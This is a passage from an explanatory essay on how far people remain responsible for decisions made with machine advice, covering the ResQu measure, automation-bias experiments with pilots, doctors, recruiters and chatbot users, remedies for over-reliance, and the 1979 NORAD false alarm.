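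Reviewer A has a 95 percent chance of acting when there is a flag, which leaves 0.286 bits of uncertainty, and a 1.25 percent chance when there is none, which leaves 0.097 bits. Weighting these by how often each case occurs gives 0.2 × 0.286 + 0.8 × 0.097 = 0.135 bits, and dividing by 0.722 gives a human share of about 0.19. For reviewer B, the same calculation gives 0.2 × 0.811 + 0.8 × 0.337 = 0.432 bits and a human share of about 0.60.

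| Reviewer | Acts on flagged cases (of 20) | Acts on other cases (of 80) | Agreement with the machine | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | 1 | 98% | 0.19 |
| B | 15 | 5 | 90% | 0.60 |

Agreement rates of 98 and 90 percent look similar, and an organisation could report either as evidence that its reviewers and software work well together. The entropy measure distinguishes them because interventions are rare. A quarter of Reviewer B's interventions come without prompting from the machine, and the reviewer ignores a quarter of the machine's flags.

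(Anyone who looks up the formula should know that the 2019 paper contains a slip. It expands the numerator as the joint entropy *H*(*X*,*Y*) minus *H*(*X*), when it should subtract *H*(*Y*). In the example above the mistake would go unnoticed, because the reviewers act exactly as often as the machine flags.)

The operator with the button scores 0 on ResQu and 1 on pivotality because the two measure different things. Pivotality measures whether the shot depended on the operator, while ResQu measures whether the operator contributed anything to the decision that was not already determined by the light.

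### Why the share falls as the machine improves

An auditor can apply the formula directly to a log of flags and choices. Predicting the share before a system exists requires a model of how the person decides. Douer and Meyer base theirs on signal detection theory, which is about telling a real signal from similar-looking noise.

Their experiments used a simple factory task that shows how the theory works. An inspector uses an item's length to judge whether it is intact or defective. Defective items tend to be longer, but the two ranges overlap, so the inspector can't always be certain from length alone. The inspector's *sensitivity*, written *d*′, is the distance between the two average lengths, in standard deviations. At *d*′ = 1 the overlap is large, and an unaided inspector judges about 69 percent of items correctly. At *d*′ = 2.3 the inspector judges about 87 percent correctly.

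The inspector also needs a threshold for rejecting an item, which depends on how common defects are and on the cost of each mistake. The best threshold is

(1 − *p*)/*p* × (gain from judging an intact item correctly) / (gain from judging a defective item correctly),

where *p* is the chance of a defect and each gain is the difference between being right and being wrong. In the experiments, 40 percent of items were defective. A correct answer earned 1 point, rejecting an intact item cost 1, and accepting a defective item cost 2. The threshold is therefore 1.5 × 2/3 = 1, so the inspector should reject an item whenever its length is more typical of defective items than of intact ones.

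A machine now judges each item separately and shows a red or green light. A red light from an accurate machine (*d*′ = 2.3) raises the chance of a defect from 40 to 82 percent. Putting 82 percent into the formula lowers the threshold to about 1/7, so the inspector should accept the item only if its length is at least seven times as typical of intact items as of defective ones. A green light lowers the chance of a defect and raises the threshold.

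An inspector with a *d*′ of 1 rarely sees a length clear enough to justify overruling the machine. This inspector should overrule about 2 percent of red lights and 1 percent of green ones, which makes the human share 12 percent. If the machine also has a *d*′ of 1, the inspector should overrule about 21 percent of red lights and 16 percent of green ones, and the human share rises to 69 percent.

The inspector in this calculation pays full attention, wants the best result, and defers to the machine because it is usually right. One should therefore expect a low human share when a sensible person works with a much better machine, even without laziness, time pressure or automation bias.

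Douer and Meyer apply the same model to a weapon that classifies possible targets. The operator's share drops below 20 percent once the machine's sensitivity is more than double the operator's, and it is close to zero at three times. When the two are equally good, the operator's share is 60 to 80 percent if both are weak detectors, because the machine's advice is of little use, and 40 to 60 percent if both are strong.

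The operator's share can rise again when the operator and the machine's designers weigh outcomes differently. Suppose the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, but its designers set its threshold more than ten times higher or lower than the operator would. The operator's share then rises from under 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent, because a machine tuned to someone else's priorities is less useful. This result depends on operators being free to act on their own priorities. Douer and Meyer assume that the value people place on an outcome doesn't depend on the machine's recommendation. A bank that punishes its officers for departing from a recommendation breaks this assumption, and the officers' real share would probably be lower than the model predicts.

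### Theoretical, measured and felt shares

Douer and Meyer tested the predictions on students in Tel Aviv, most of them engineers. In the first experiment, 60 people saw rectangles of varying height on a screen, with a red or green square above, and accepted or rejected each one. Half had an easy task (*d*′ = 2.3) and half a hard one (*d*′ = 1). Everyone did 100 trials with a weak machine and 100 with an accurate one. The first 50 with each were mainly for practice.

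In the second experiment, 30 people did the hard task with two accurate machines. One had the same threshold as before. The other was extremely cautious and caught 99.6 percent of defective items, but it showed a red light for 80 percent of all items, and only about half of those were defective.

After working with each machine, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they had relied on it and whether they could have done as well without it. Douer and Meyer combined three of these ratings into a score for felt responsibility, where a higher score means that participants felt they had contributed more themselves.

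| Participants | Machine | Theoretical share | Measured share | Felt (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard task | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy task | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy task | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Hard task, second experiment | Accurate | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Hard task, second experiment | Accurate but very cautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

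The predicted and measured averages have a correlation of 0.98, and the measured and felt averages have a correlation of 0.94. Each correlation rests on only six points, and a high correlation is compatible with a consistent error. In five of the six rows, people contributed more than the theory predicts. Where the machine was far better than they were, they contributed more than three times the predicted amount.

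That extra contribution made the decisions worse. With the accurate machine, participants on the hard task reached a combined sensitivity of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the machine alone. They got about 84 answers in 100 right, while someone who always followed the machine's light would have got 87. The machine still helped them a great deal, since they would have got about 69 right alone, but they overestimated their own ability and gave their own judgment too much weight. An organisation that tries to raise its reviewers' ResQu scores could unintentionally make their decisions worse in the same way.

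The cautious machine was exactly as good at telling the two kinds of item apart as the other accurate machine, but participants rated its ability at 3.6 out of 7, compared with 5.9 for the other. They handled its red lights almost perfectly but made the mistake of second-guessing its green lights, which were right 99 percent of the time.

How much people felt they had contributed depended more on how good they thought the machine was than on what they had actually done. Their answers also varied with the question. Participants on the hard task rated their own contribution with the accurate machine at 2.5, but gave 4.3 when asked whether a human aided by that machine remains responsible. Douer and Meyer normalised the two sets of answers before comparing them, and concluded that people judge others much as they judge themselves. The pattern across machines is similar, but normalising removes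 the difference in level. That difference might mean that people consider someone responsible for a job to which that person adds little.

The machine's role also seems to affect how observers assign responsibility. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, a study of a fictional legal decision, 300 participants held a human reviewer more responsible when AI only supplied information than when it had a larger role. But the descriptions changed the reviewer's authority along with the AI's role, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two.

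### Supervising and being advised

The original ResQu model predicts the same human share whether the operator must approve each engagement or can only stop it, because the same person receives the same information and has the last word in both cases. Douer and Meyer infer that the difference between "in the loop" and "on the loop" may not always be as large as people think. However, their model ignores time, so it does not account for the difference between a veto that must come within ten seconds and an approval that can wait until morning.

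The prediction also assumes that people will put the same effort into both roles. In *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making*, Saad and Meyer (2025) tested whether the way a system presents the machine's role affects what people do. They gave 400 participants a detection task with automated help and adapted the ResQu model to account for this context. People contributed less to the outcome when they supervised the automation's decisions than when it only advised them. Behaviour generally matched the adapted model.

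This is a reason not to treat the two arrangements as interchangeable. If the bank moved its officers from approving each refusal letter to stopping the ones they disagreed with, their share of the decision would probably fall, even with the same files, time and power to say no. Baum and Laux distinguish a gate from a switch by what happens when nobody acts, but Saad and Meyer's result suggests that the choice between them also affects how much people do.

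### Independence is not quality

ResQu measures how independent a person's choices are of the machine, but not how good those choices are. A reviewer who ignores the machine and tosses a coin for each case gets the maximum score of 1, because heads and tails are equally likely whether or not the machine has raised a flag.

The result is just as strange for a reviewer who acts on every unflagged case and no flagged one. This reviewer disagrees with the machine in all 100 cases but scores zero, because the flag predicts each choice perfectly. If a reviewer never acts, the formula is undefined because there is no uncertainty to divide.

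These cases are artificial, but a more ordinary one is harder to interpret. Reviewer A, with a share of 0.19, might be accepting the machine's recommendations without reading the files, or might be reading every file closely and agreeing with a machine that is usually right. Both would produce the same log and the same score. So a low share, like frequent agreement, cannot establish de facto control by the machine. A bank could find out more by having officers record a judgement before they see the recommendation, or by planting a few files with recommendations it knows are wrong.

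George and colleagues come closer to measuring what a person could have done, but only for physical movement. If a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path, their score is the fraction of the pedestrian's collision-free movements that the robot has removed, compared with what it would normally be expected to do. If the expected behavior would have left the pedestrian 50 such movements and the robot leaves 20, the robot scores 0.6. A similar count would be much harder to make for a loan officer, whose options depend on time, knowledge and penalties as well as on what the software permits.

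How often people take advice needs to be measured separately from how well they tell good advice from bad, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) provides a way to do this. Suppose a person alone is right on 70 percent of yes-or-no questions and a machine on 80 percent, with unrelated errors. Both are right on 56 percent of the questions. They disagree on 38 percent, made up of 24 percent where the machine is right and 14 percent where the person is. Someone who always defers to the machine is right 80 percent of the time, the same as the machine. Someone who tosses a coin at each disagreement is right on 56 + 12 + 7 = 75 percent. But a person who accepts 80 percent of the machine's corrections and only 20 percent of its mistakes is right on about 86 percent, which is better than either alone. This person and the coin-tosser both overrule the machine fairly often, but only this person's interventions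 raise accuracy above the machine's 80 percent.

The score also has practical limits. When departures are rare, a single case can change it a lot. If reviewer A had acted on all 20 flagged cases instead of 19, the share would have dropped from 0.19 to about 0.10, so a log of 100 cases is far too short for a firm conclusion. The model also assumes that people and machines behave the same way throughout, which is untrue while a reviewer is still learning or getting tired. Saad and Meyer's *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* develops a version for decisions that change over time. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), which shows how to evaluate an operator's share, describes itself as an initial step towards measuring responsibility in real life.

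The share is also an average, so it cannot determine how much a person contributed in one case. A Patriot crew's share across thousands of radar tracks would not establish how much the crew contributed to shooting down the Tornado. Pivotality is the more natural measure for a single event, even though it gives generous credit to people who merely rubber-stamp a machine's recommendation. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), a later paper in the same line of research, addresses past events.

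All of this concerns the share of the person at the end of the process. The remainder includes the choices of other people, such as the bank's risk team, as well as the machine's share.

### When the person and the machine see the same evidence

In the weapon example, the operator and the machine observe uncorrelated properties of the target, which might be its optical and electromagnetic signatures. The operator therefore has a real chance of catching the machine's mistakes. If each wrongly clears 1 dangerous object in 10, and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only 1 in 100.

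A shared faulty input removes that protection. If the person and the machine rely on the same wrong record, they can make the same mistake, and in the worst case they miss all 10 in 100 together. A shared input also makes the theoretical human share wrong. When two weak detectors have separate evidence, as in the factory task, the human's share is 69 percent. If they read the same measurement and apply the same threshold, their choices are identical and the share is zero, even if the person never looked at the machine's output. A low score can therefore appear where the machine had no influence.

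People can also misjudge how much of their evidence a machine shares. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models someone who treats a machine's advice as independent when it partly repeats what the person already knows. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 50 percent chance of having a disease, and a blood test raises that to 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1. Software that has read only the same test also reports 80 percent. The report gives the doctor no new evidence, but a doctor who treats it as independent confirmation will multiply the odds by four again and arrive at 16 to 1, or 94 percent.

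In this model, advice helps only if the benefit of its new information exceeds the harm from double-counting. With little overlap, advice helps even a person who double-counts. With moderate overlap, advice from a weak machine makes the person's decisions worse, and only a sufficiently capable machine improves them. With high overlap, either the person should decide without the advice or the machine should decide alone. Amin and colleagues measure overlap as the fraction of the machine's information that the person already has, and find that it stays roughly constant as a machine improves, provided the machine draws on the same pool of sources. A better machine reading the same records would therefore give the person more new information, but also more repeated evidence to count twice.

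## How machine advice changes what people decide

The inspector in Douer and Meyer's model works out what a machine's signal is worth and defers to it accordingly. Few people do that calculation at work, and advice can change their decisions in less deliberate ways.

Machine advice can change a decision by directing attention. If a bank's software highlights three lines of a loan applicant's account statement, the loan officer will read those three and probably skim the rest, so the officer is likely to miss any problem the software missed. Advice also sets a starting point. Suppose the officer, reading the file alone, would put the chance of default at 6 percent, but the screen shows 12. An officer who gives the machine's figure 70 percent of the weight arrives at 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 6 = 10.2 percent, which is just over the bank's cut-off of 10, and refuses someone they would otherwise have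 accepted. That weight may be right if the software is good, but an officer who starts from the machine's figure may never find out what they would have estimated alone.

Advice can also replace a search for other evidence, as when the officer doesn't phone the applicant because the score seems to have settled the matter. It can also supply an excuse. An officer who can answer a complaint with "The software recommended it" has less reason to look further. These routes overlap, and researchers usually can't tell which of them affected a decision if their experiment records only people's final choices.

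### Following wrong advice and missing what the machine missed

Research on automation bias distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. The standard reference is an experiment that the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes it as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help, and Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, gives the details.

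Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their symbol passed a point on the map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and what to press. The aid was right about 88 of 100 events. It missed six and gave wrong directions for another six. The researchers told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always correct.

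Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 3 percent for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 65 percent of its wrong directions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one of these students followed none of the wrong directions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events in 100, compared with 84 for those without it. Calculating from Skitka's averages, each correct announcement raised the chance of a correct response by about 13 percentage points, and each failure lowered it by about 52. The aid therefore did more good than harm as long as it was right more than about four times for every failure, and it was right about seven times. An employer who looked only at overall accuracy would see a modest improvement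 and miss the new errors, which were concentrated in the cases where a human check mattered most.

Excessive faith in the aid does not explain these results very well. The students followed the aid even though they underrated it, estimating on average that it announced about 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both types, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. This fits the idea that people use advice as an excuse, but the students answered the questionnaire after the flights, and some may have been explaining what they had just done.

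Professional pilots make similar errors. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down after the false message, then said in a questionnaire that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that when pilots described their decisions, they were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A person who accepts wrong advice may sincerely believe that they checked it, so their account is weak evidence of how much the machine influenced them.

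### Biased recommendations in hiring

Hiring decisions usually have no correct answer to check against, so machine advice can change them without anyone making a visible mistake. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people in the United States screened job applicants for 16 occupations. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two qualified candidates were white and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified and helped disguise the study's purpose. Anyone who picked three qualified people therefore had to favour one group by two to one.

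The researchers matched the four qualified résumés closely, and participants showed no significant preference without advice. For high-status jobs, they favoured the white candidates 49 percent of the time without advice, 90 percent when a simulated AI recommended only white candidates, and 9 percent when it recommended only the others. Milder bias had a proportionate effect. When the AI favoured white candidates 74 percent of the time, a rate modelled on real language models, participants favoured them 75 percent of the time. Reversing that bias lowered the figure to 25 percent.

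In an exploratory analysis, even participants who called the AI's recommendations poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when it recommended only non-white candidates. Hiring experience made no detectable difference to how much the recommendations influenced participants.

These effects are very large, partly because the candidates were similar. A participant who used the recommendation to break a tie lost nothing in that one decision, and the harm appears only when many people break ties in the same direction. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment cannot show how many people would have accepted a clearly bad choice. It is closer to the situation Kozlovski describes, in which the reasons leave several options open and the machine quietly settles the choice. Shortlists probably contain many such near-ties.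 The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80 percent of organisations using AI hiring tools said they reject nobody without human review. The experiment suggests that this review would let most of the bias through when candidates are nearly tied.

### Wrong answers from a chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested advice that people were free to ignore. Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Most participants could ask ChatGPT for help. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others,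 always with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, participants without the chatbot got 46 percent of the puzzles right. Those who had it got 71 percent right when it was set to give correct answers and 32 percent when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they accepted 93 percent of its correct answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones.

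The 80 percent figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own. Without help, participants missed more than half of the puzzles. Access to a wrong answer lowered accuracy by 14 points across everyone who had the chatbot, including those who didn't use it. If having the chatbot available did not affect the people who ignored it, the drop among those who consulted it was about 27 points (14.3 divided by 0.528), which is still a big effect. By the same calculation, a correct answer raised accuracy by about 46 points.

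Having the chatbot also raised participants' average confidence from 65 to 77 percent, although about half of its answers were wrong and participants' accuracy rose by only about five points. Participants who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and stops reasoning about the question. They distinguish it from automation bias, which they treat as a set of specific errors, and from sensible delegation, such as using a calculator. But the experiments recorded answers, confidence and use of the chatbot, which do not directly show whether someone stopped thinking. A participant who believed that ChatGPT was better at puzzles might follow it deliberately. Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the theory to managers and also makes a broader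 claim that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. The experiments did not compare the three, and puzzles with one right answer are a narrow basis for a claim about decisions in general.

### Wrong advice to doctors

Doctors have expertise that people solving puzzles online may lack, and much more to lose. The review *Augmentation or erosion* identifies a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of how wrong advice affects doctors. They showed 50 mammograms to 27 radiologists, along with suggested ratings on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, which the radiologists thought came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

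| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Expertise helped, but even very experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. The gaps in the table are between cases with wrong suggestions and cases with right ones, so part of each gap probably comes from the right suggestions helping. The suggestions were also wrong more often than a hospital would probably tolerate, and a radiologist who met so many wrong suggestions in practice might stop trusting the system.

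*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a more recent randomized trial, run in Pakistan from June to August 2025, in which doctors were free to ignore a chatbot's advice. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT. For some physicians, the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in its suggestions. About 70 percent of participants consulted it, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The course did not make them immune, but because every participant had taken it, the trial cannot show whether it made them less vulnerable.

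### When people make up their minds

In all of these experiments, people had the advice, or could get it, before answering, and that timing may matter a great deal. *Aided Decision Processes in Dynamic Events* (2025) reports an experiment in which people worked through a series of linked decisions with a decision support system. They mostly made up their minds in the first stage. They typically took longer to decide with the system, so they were not just copying it to save effort. They largely followed sound decision rules, but they weighed the advice by their own estimate of the system's accuracy, which was sometimes wrong.

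If people make up their minds early, a later correction has to change them. An officer who sees a "decline" recommendation before opening the file may read everything that follows as a reason to decline. A better explanation or a second score further down the screen would then come too late in many cases.

Advice can also keep influencing people's decisions after it stops. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), people diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark cells or more light ones. A simulated AI was right about five types of sample and always wrong about a sixth. In one of the experiments, people who had worked with this AI misclassified 35 percent of the samples it got wrong, compared with 4 percent for people working alone. After the researchers switched the AI off, those who had used it still misclassified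 24 percent of these samples, compared with 6 percent for those who had never had it. People may therefore keep making some of a faulty tool's errors after it is removed. The follow-up came immediately after the first task, so the experiment cannot show how long this lasts.

### People who ignore good advice

People can also rely too little on a machine. Participants in Douer and Meyer's experiments made worse decisions than an accurate machine because they gave their own judgement too much weight, and doctors appear to do the same. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomized trial with 50 physicians, found that access to an AI model did not significantly improve their diagnoses. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76 percent with the model and 74 percent with conventional resources alone. The model alone scored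 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so physicians with the model gained only about an eighth of that advantage.

That trial dates from 2024, and later results are a little better. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later randomized trial in which GPT-4 produced a modest improvement, and other work suggesting larger benefits when doctors receive training or use the model in a shared routine. Some of the gap may also come from testing with written cases, which present information that someone has already gathered and sorted. This probably suits a language model better than a consultation with a patient would.

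The same group of people can make both errors. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants answered nearly half of the puzzles without consulting the chatbot, including many that it would have answered correctly. When they did consult it, they accepted most of its wrong answers.

Some experts are fairly good at rejecting wrong advice. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 20 difficult cases with scans to 101 American radiologists, who wrote their diagnoses in their own words. Some of them saw a diagnosis from GPT-4, which was right in 15 of the 20 cases. Those who saw a wrong diagnosis gave the same one about 25 to 31 percent of the time. Participants in the mammogram experiment followed wrong advice far more often. Naming a disease may require more independent thought than choosing a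 rating on a short scale, and these radiologists had not first seen ten correct suggestions in a row.

Resistance also varies among people without special expertise. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer of the chatbot's wrong answers, while those with greater trust in AI followed more.

Evidence from real clinics is scarcer and less worrying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which some doctors received AI-written reports before seeing patients. A classifier trained to distinguish these doctors' notes from those of colleagues without reports did little better than chance. The researchers also found no significant differences in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence about errors,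 because the comparison detects systematic differences between groups and would barely change if a doctor followed one wrong suggestion in fifty.

### Which remedies work

The two remedies with the largest measured effects are payment combined with immediate feedback, and a lesson on automation bias. Each reduced how often people followed wrong advice by a little over 20 percentage points, but people still followed it about half the time. The table compares rates within each experiment because the tasks and measures differ too much for comparisons between experiments to mean much.

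| Remedy | Source | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson on automation bias | Skitka | Wrong directions followed | 64% | 43% |
| Order to verify every direction | Skitka | Wrong directions followed | 64% | 55%, not significant |
| Warning that AI can err | Vicente and Matute | Errors where the AI was wrong | 30% | 17% |
| The same warning, repeated experiment | Vicente and Matute | Errors where the AI was wrong | 35% | 32%, not significant |
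| Payment and immediate feedback | Shaw and Nave | Wrong answers followed | 80% | 58% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Spitzer and colleagues | Wrong diagnoses followed | 25–31% | 30% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | Spitzer and colleagues | Wrong diagnoses followed | 25–31% | 63–80% |

Warnings are easy to add to almost any system, but their results have been mixed. Vicente and Matute first tested the effect of telling students how accurate the AI was, in an experiment with 175 students. Those who read that 20 percent of its recommendations were wrong made errors on 13 percent of the samples where it misled them, compared with 20 percent for those who read that 80 percent were correct and 29 percent for those given no information. The difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant. Only the negative wording did significantly better than no information, and only in the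 second half of the task.

A general warning that AI can be biased or mistaken worked well with 198 people recruited online, but made almost no difference when Vicente and Matute repeated the test with 243. They argue that the warning still helped after the AI was gone, because people who had read it no longer differed significantly from people who had never used the AI, while those who hadn't read it did. But the error rates of the warned and unwarned groups, 15 and 24 percent, were not significantly different from each other. A warning may help, but it is a risky main safeguard for a bank.

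Skitka's report suggests that the content of a warning matters. In an experiment with 144 students, telling people that they must verify the aid's directions had no significant effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each message. Explaining how people come to rely too heavily on such aids reduced errors of commission (following wrong directions) but had no effect on errors of omission (missing problems the aid didn't flag). This is understandable, because people who have learned to doubt the aid can question each recommendation when it appears, but nothing prompts them to look for a problem it missed. For example, a recruiter can check the five candidates on a shortlist, but finding out whether the software wrongly dropped someone means reading some of the other 195 applications.

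In the same experiment, 48 students worked alone and the others worked in pairs, with both members responsible for monitoring. The pairs made about as many errors of each type as the students working alone. Skitka had considered that a colleague might catch what the first person missed, or that each might leave the checking to the other. The co-pilots also had arithmetic problems to solve, so a colleague with nothing else to do might have been more useful. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about adding a second approver to a process that already has one.

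The effect of explaining a machine's advice is the most disputed. Explanations are meant to show people the machine's reasoning so that they notice when it goes wrong. Vicente and Matute cite some studies in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice and others in which they increased it. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which they also cite, pooled earlier experiments and found that explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together.

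Spitzer and colleagues also report that the form of an AI's explanation can affect accuracy. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12 percentage points more accurate than those with no AI, and 7 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A list of five possible diagnoses, ranked by likelihood, did not significantly improve accuracy.

The paper concludes that reasoning helps physicians to identify and correct the model's errors, but its figures give this only limited support. Radiologists accepted about as many wrong diagnoses with the reasoning as without it. The model also got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step, instead of 15, so these radiologists had slightly better advice. When the analysis included only cases that the model got right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning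 was no longer significant, though this also removed many of the cases in which advice could make a difference. The reasoning may have helped mainly by persuading radiologists to accept correct diagnoses, which would be a benefit but would not protect patients from wrong ones.

When the first entry in a ranked list was wrong, radiologists who saw the list still followed that entry most of the time. This result is more worrying, because doctors are trained to consider several possible diagnoses and a list seems to encourage this. However, each format was wrong in only a few cases (seven for the list's first entry, five for the plain diagnosis and four for the step-by-step version), and these were not all the same cases, so a few unusually persuasive errors could account for much of the difference between formats.

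In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, 238 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent in a control group, and also accepted slightly more of its correct ones. They had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is more useful than becoming more suspicious of every answer. Because the experiment combined payment with feedback, it cannot separate their effects. Immediate feedback is also hard to provide outside a laboratory. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

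Holding professional pilots accountable for their decisions had no significant effect in a study by Mosier and colleagues. However, pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. This second finding comes from an analysis done after the fact, and conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

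Wilson, Sim and colleagues tried a remedy for bias by having some participants take a test of unconscious associations between race and status before screening the résumés. For high-status jobs, this appeared to increase the selection of Black and Hispanic candidates by about 13 percent, though none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The test did not measurably change how strongly people followed the AI, so it may influence their own preferences rather than protect them against a biased recommendation.

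The two remaining remedies are to make people decide before they see the advice and to make them pause before accepting it. None of these experiments tested either remedy directly, but their results are relevant to both. More time alone does not seem to be enough. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, participants with unlimited time followed 75 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, and those with 30 seconds per puzzle followed 72 percent. A compulsory pause would probably need to give people something to do, such as checking a particular fact.

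The case for deciding first is stronger, though still indirect. If people tend to make up their minds at the first stage, a bank officer who records a judgement before seeing the score at least has something to compare the score with. The officer could then notice a disagreement and phone the applicant, but would also need more than twelve seconds per file.

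## When the information going in is wrong

The researchers in those experiments planted the errors, so they knew which advice was wrong. At work, nobody has a list of the errors, and the mistake is often in the information the machine received. Software that works as designed will still give bad advice if its input is faulty.

Inputs can be faulty in different ways, and a check that catches one kind of fault can miss another. If a clerk at the bank enters a loan applicant's income as 3,000 euros instead of 30,000, comparing the record with the tax return will reveal the mistake. If the file lists a debt that the applicant repaid last year, the record is outdated but will still match the original loan papers. Outdated records are also at issue in the strike on the school in Minab, Iran.

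Missing information is harder to notice than incorrect information because there is nothing to look at. Software can make this worse by storing the gap as a zero, so that "we have no record of any savings" becomes "the applicant has no savings". Information can also be accurate but about something else, as when a bank pulls the credit history of a different person with the same name. Checking that history for errors won't reveal the mix-up.

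### A simulated attack on live displays

On 9 November 1979, the displays at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a huge Soviet attack on its way, but the attack was a test scenario. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, calls this a distortion. NORAD's computers were running software that simulated an attack as part of a test, and its output somehow reached the regular display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

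The false attack looked real because it arrived through the normal channel. It also appeared at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, and at the Pentagon's command centre. The agreement between these two displays and NORAD's own meant little because NORAD's computers had supplied all three. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was false and were right to begin the alert procedures. *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) contains his account, along with memos by Odom and Brzezinski.

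Officers could check the display against evidence that had not passed through it. In the Senate report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain that the warning system relied on two different physical effects. Satellites detected the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars tracked the missile itself. Something that resembles a rocket's heat on a satellite sensor is unlikely to also resemble a missile on radar. Some sensors also sent data directly to the other command posts, so officers there did not depend entirely on NORAD's analysis.

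NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the way, but radars had detected no missiles and satellites had detected no launches. According to Brown's memo, both systems were working normally, which matters because a broken sensor would also show nothing during a real attack. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed the discrepancy within a minute, and an emergency conference ruled out an attack in less than six minutes.

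Ten fighters still took off because of the alarm, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president. Brown found the incident reassuring overall, since nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft and people had overridden the computer's mistake. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, was less reassured. In testimony to a congressional committee, GAO (1985) said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" during the false warnings of this period. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes the main remedy, a separate $16 million test centre, so nobody had to test software on the live computers.

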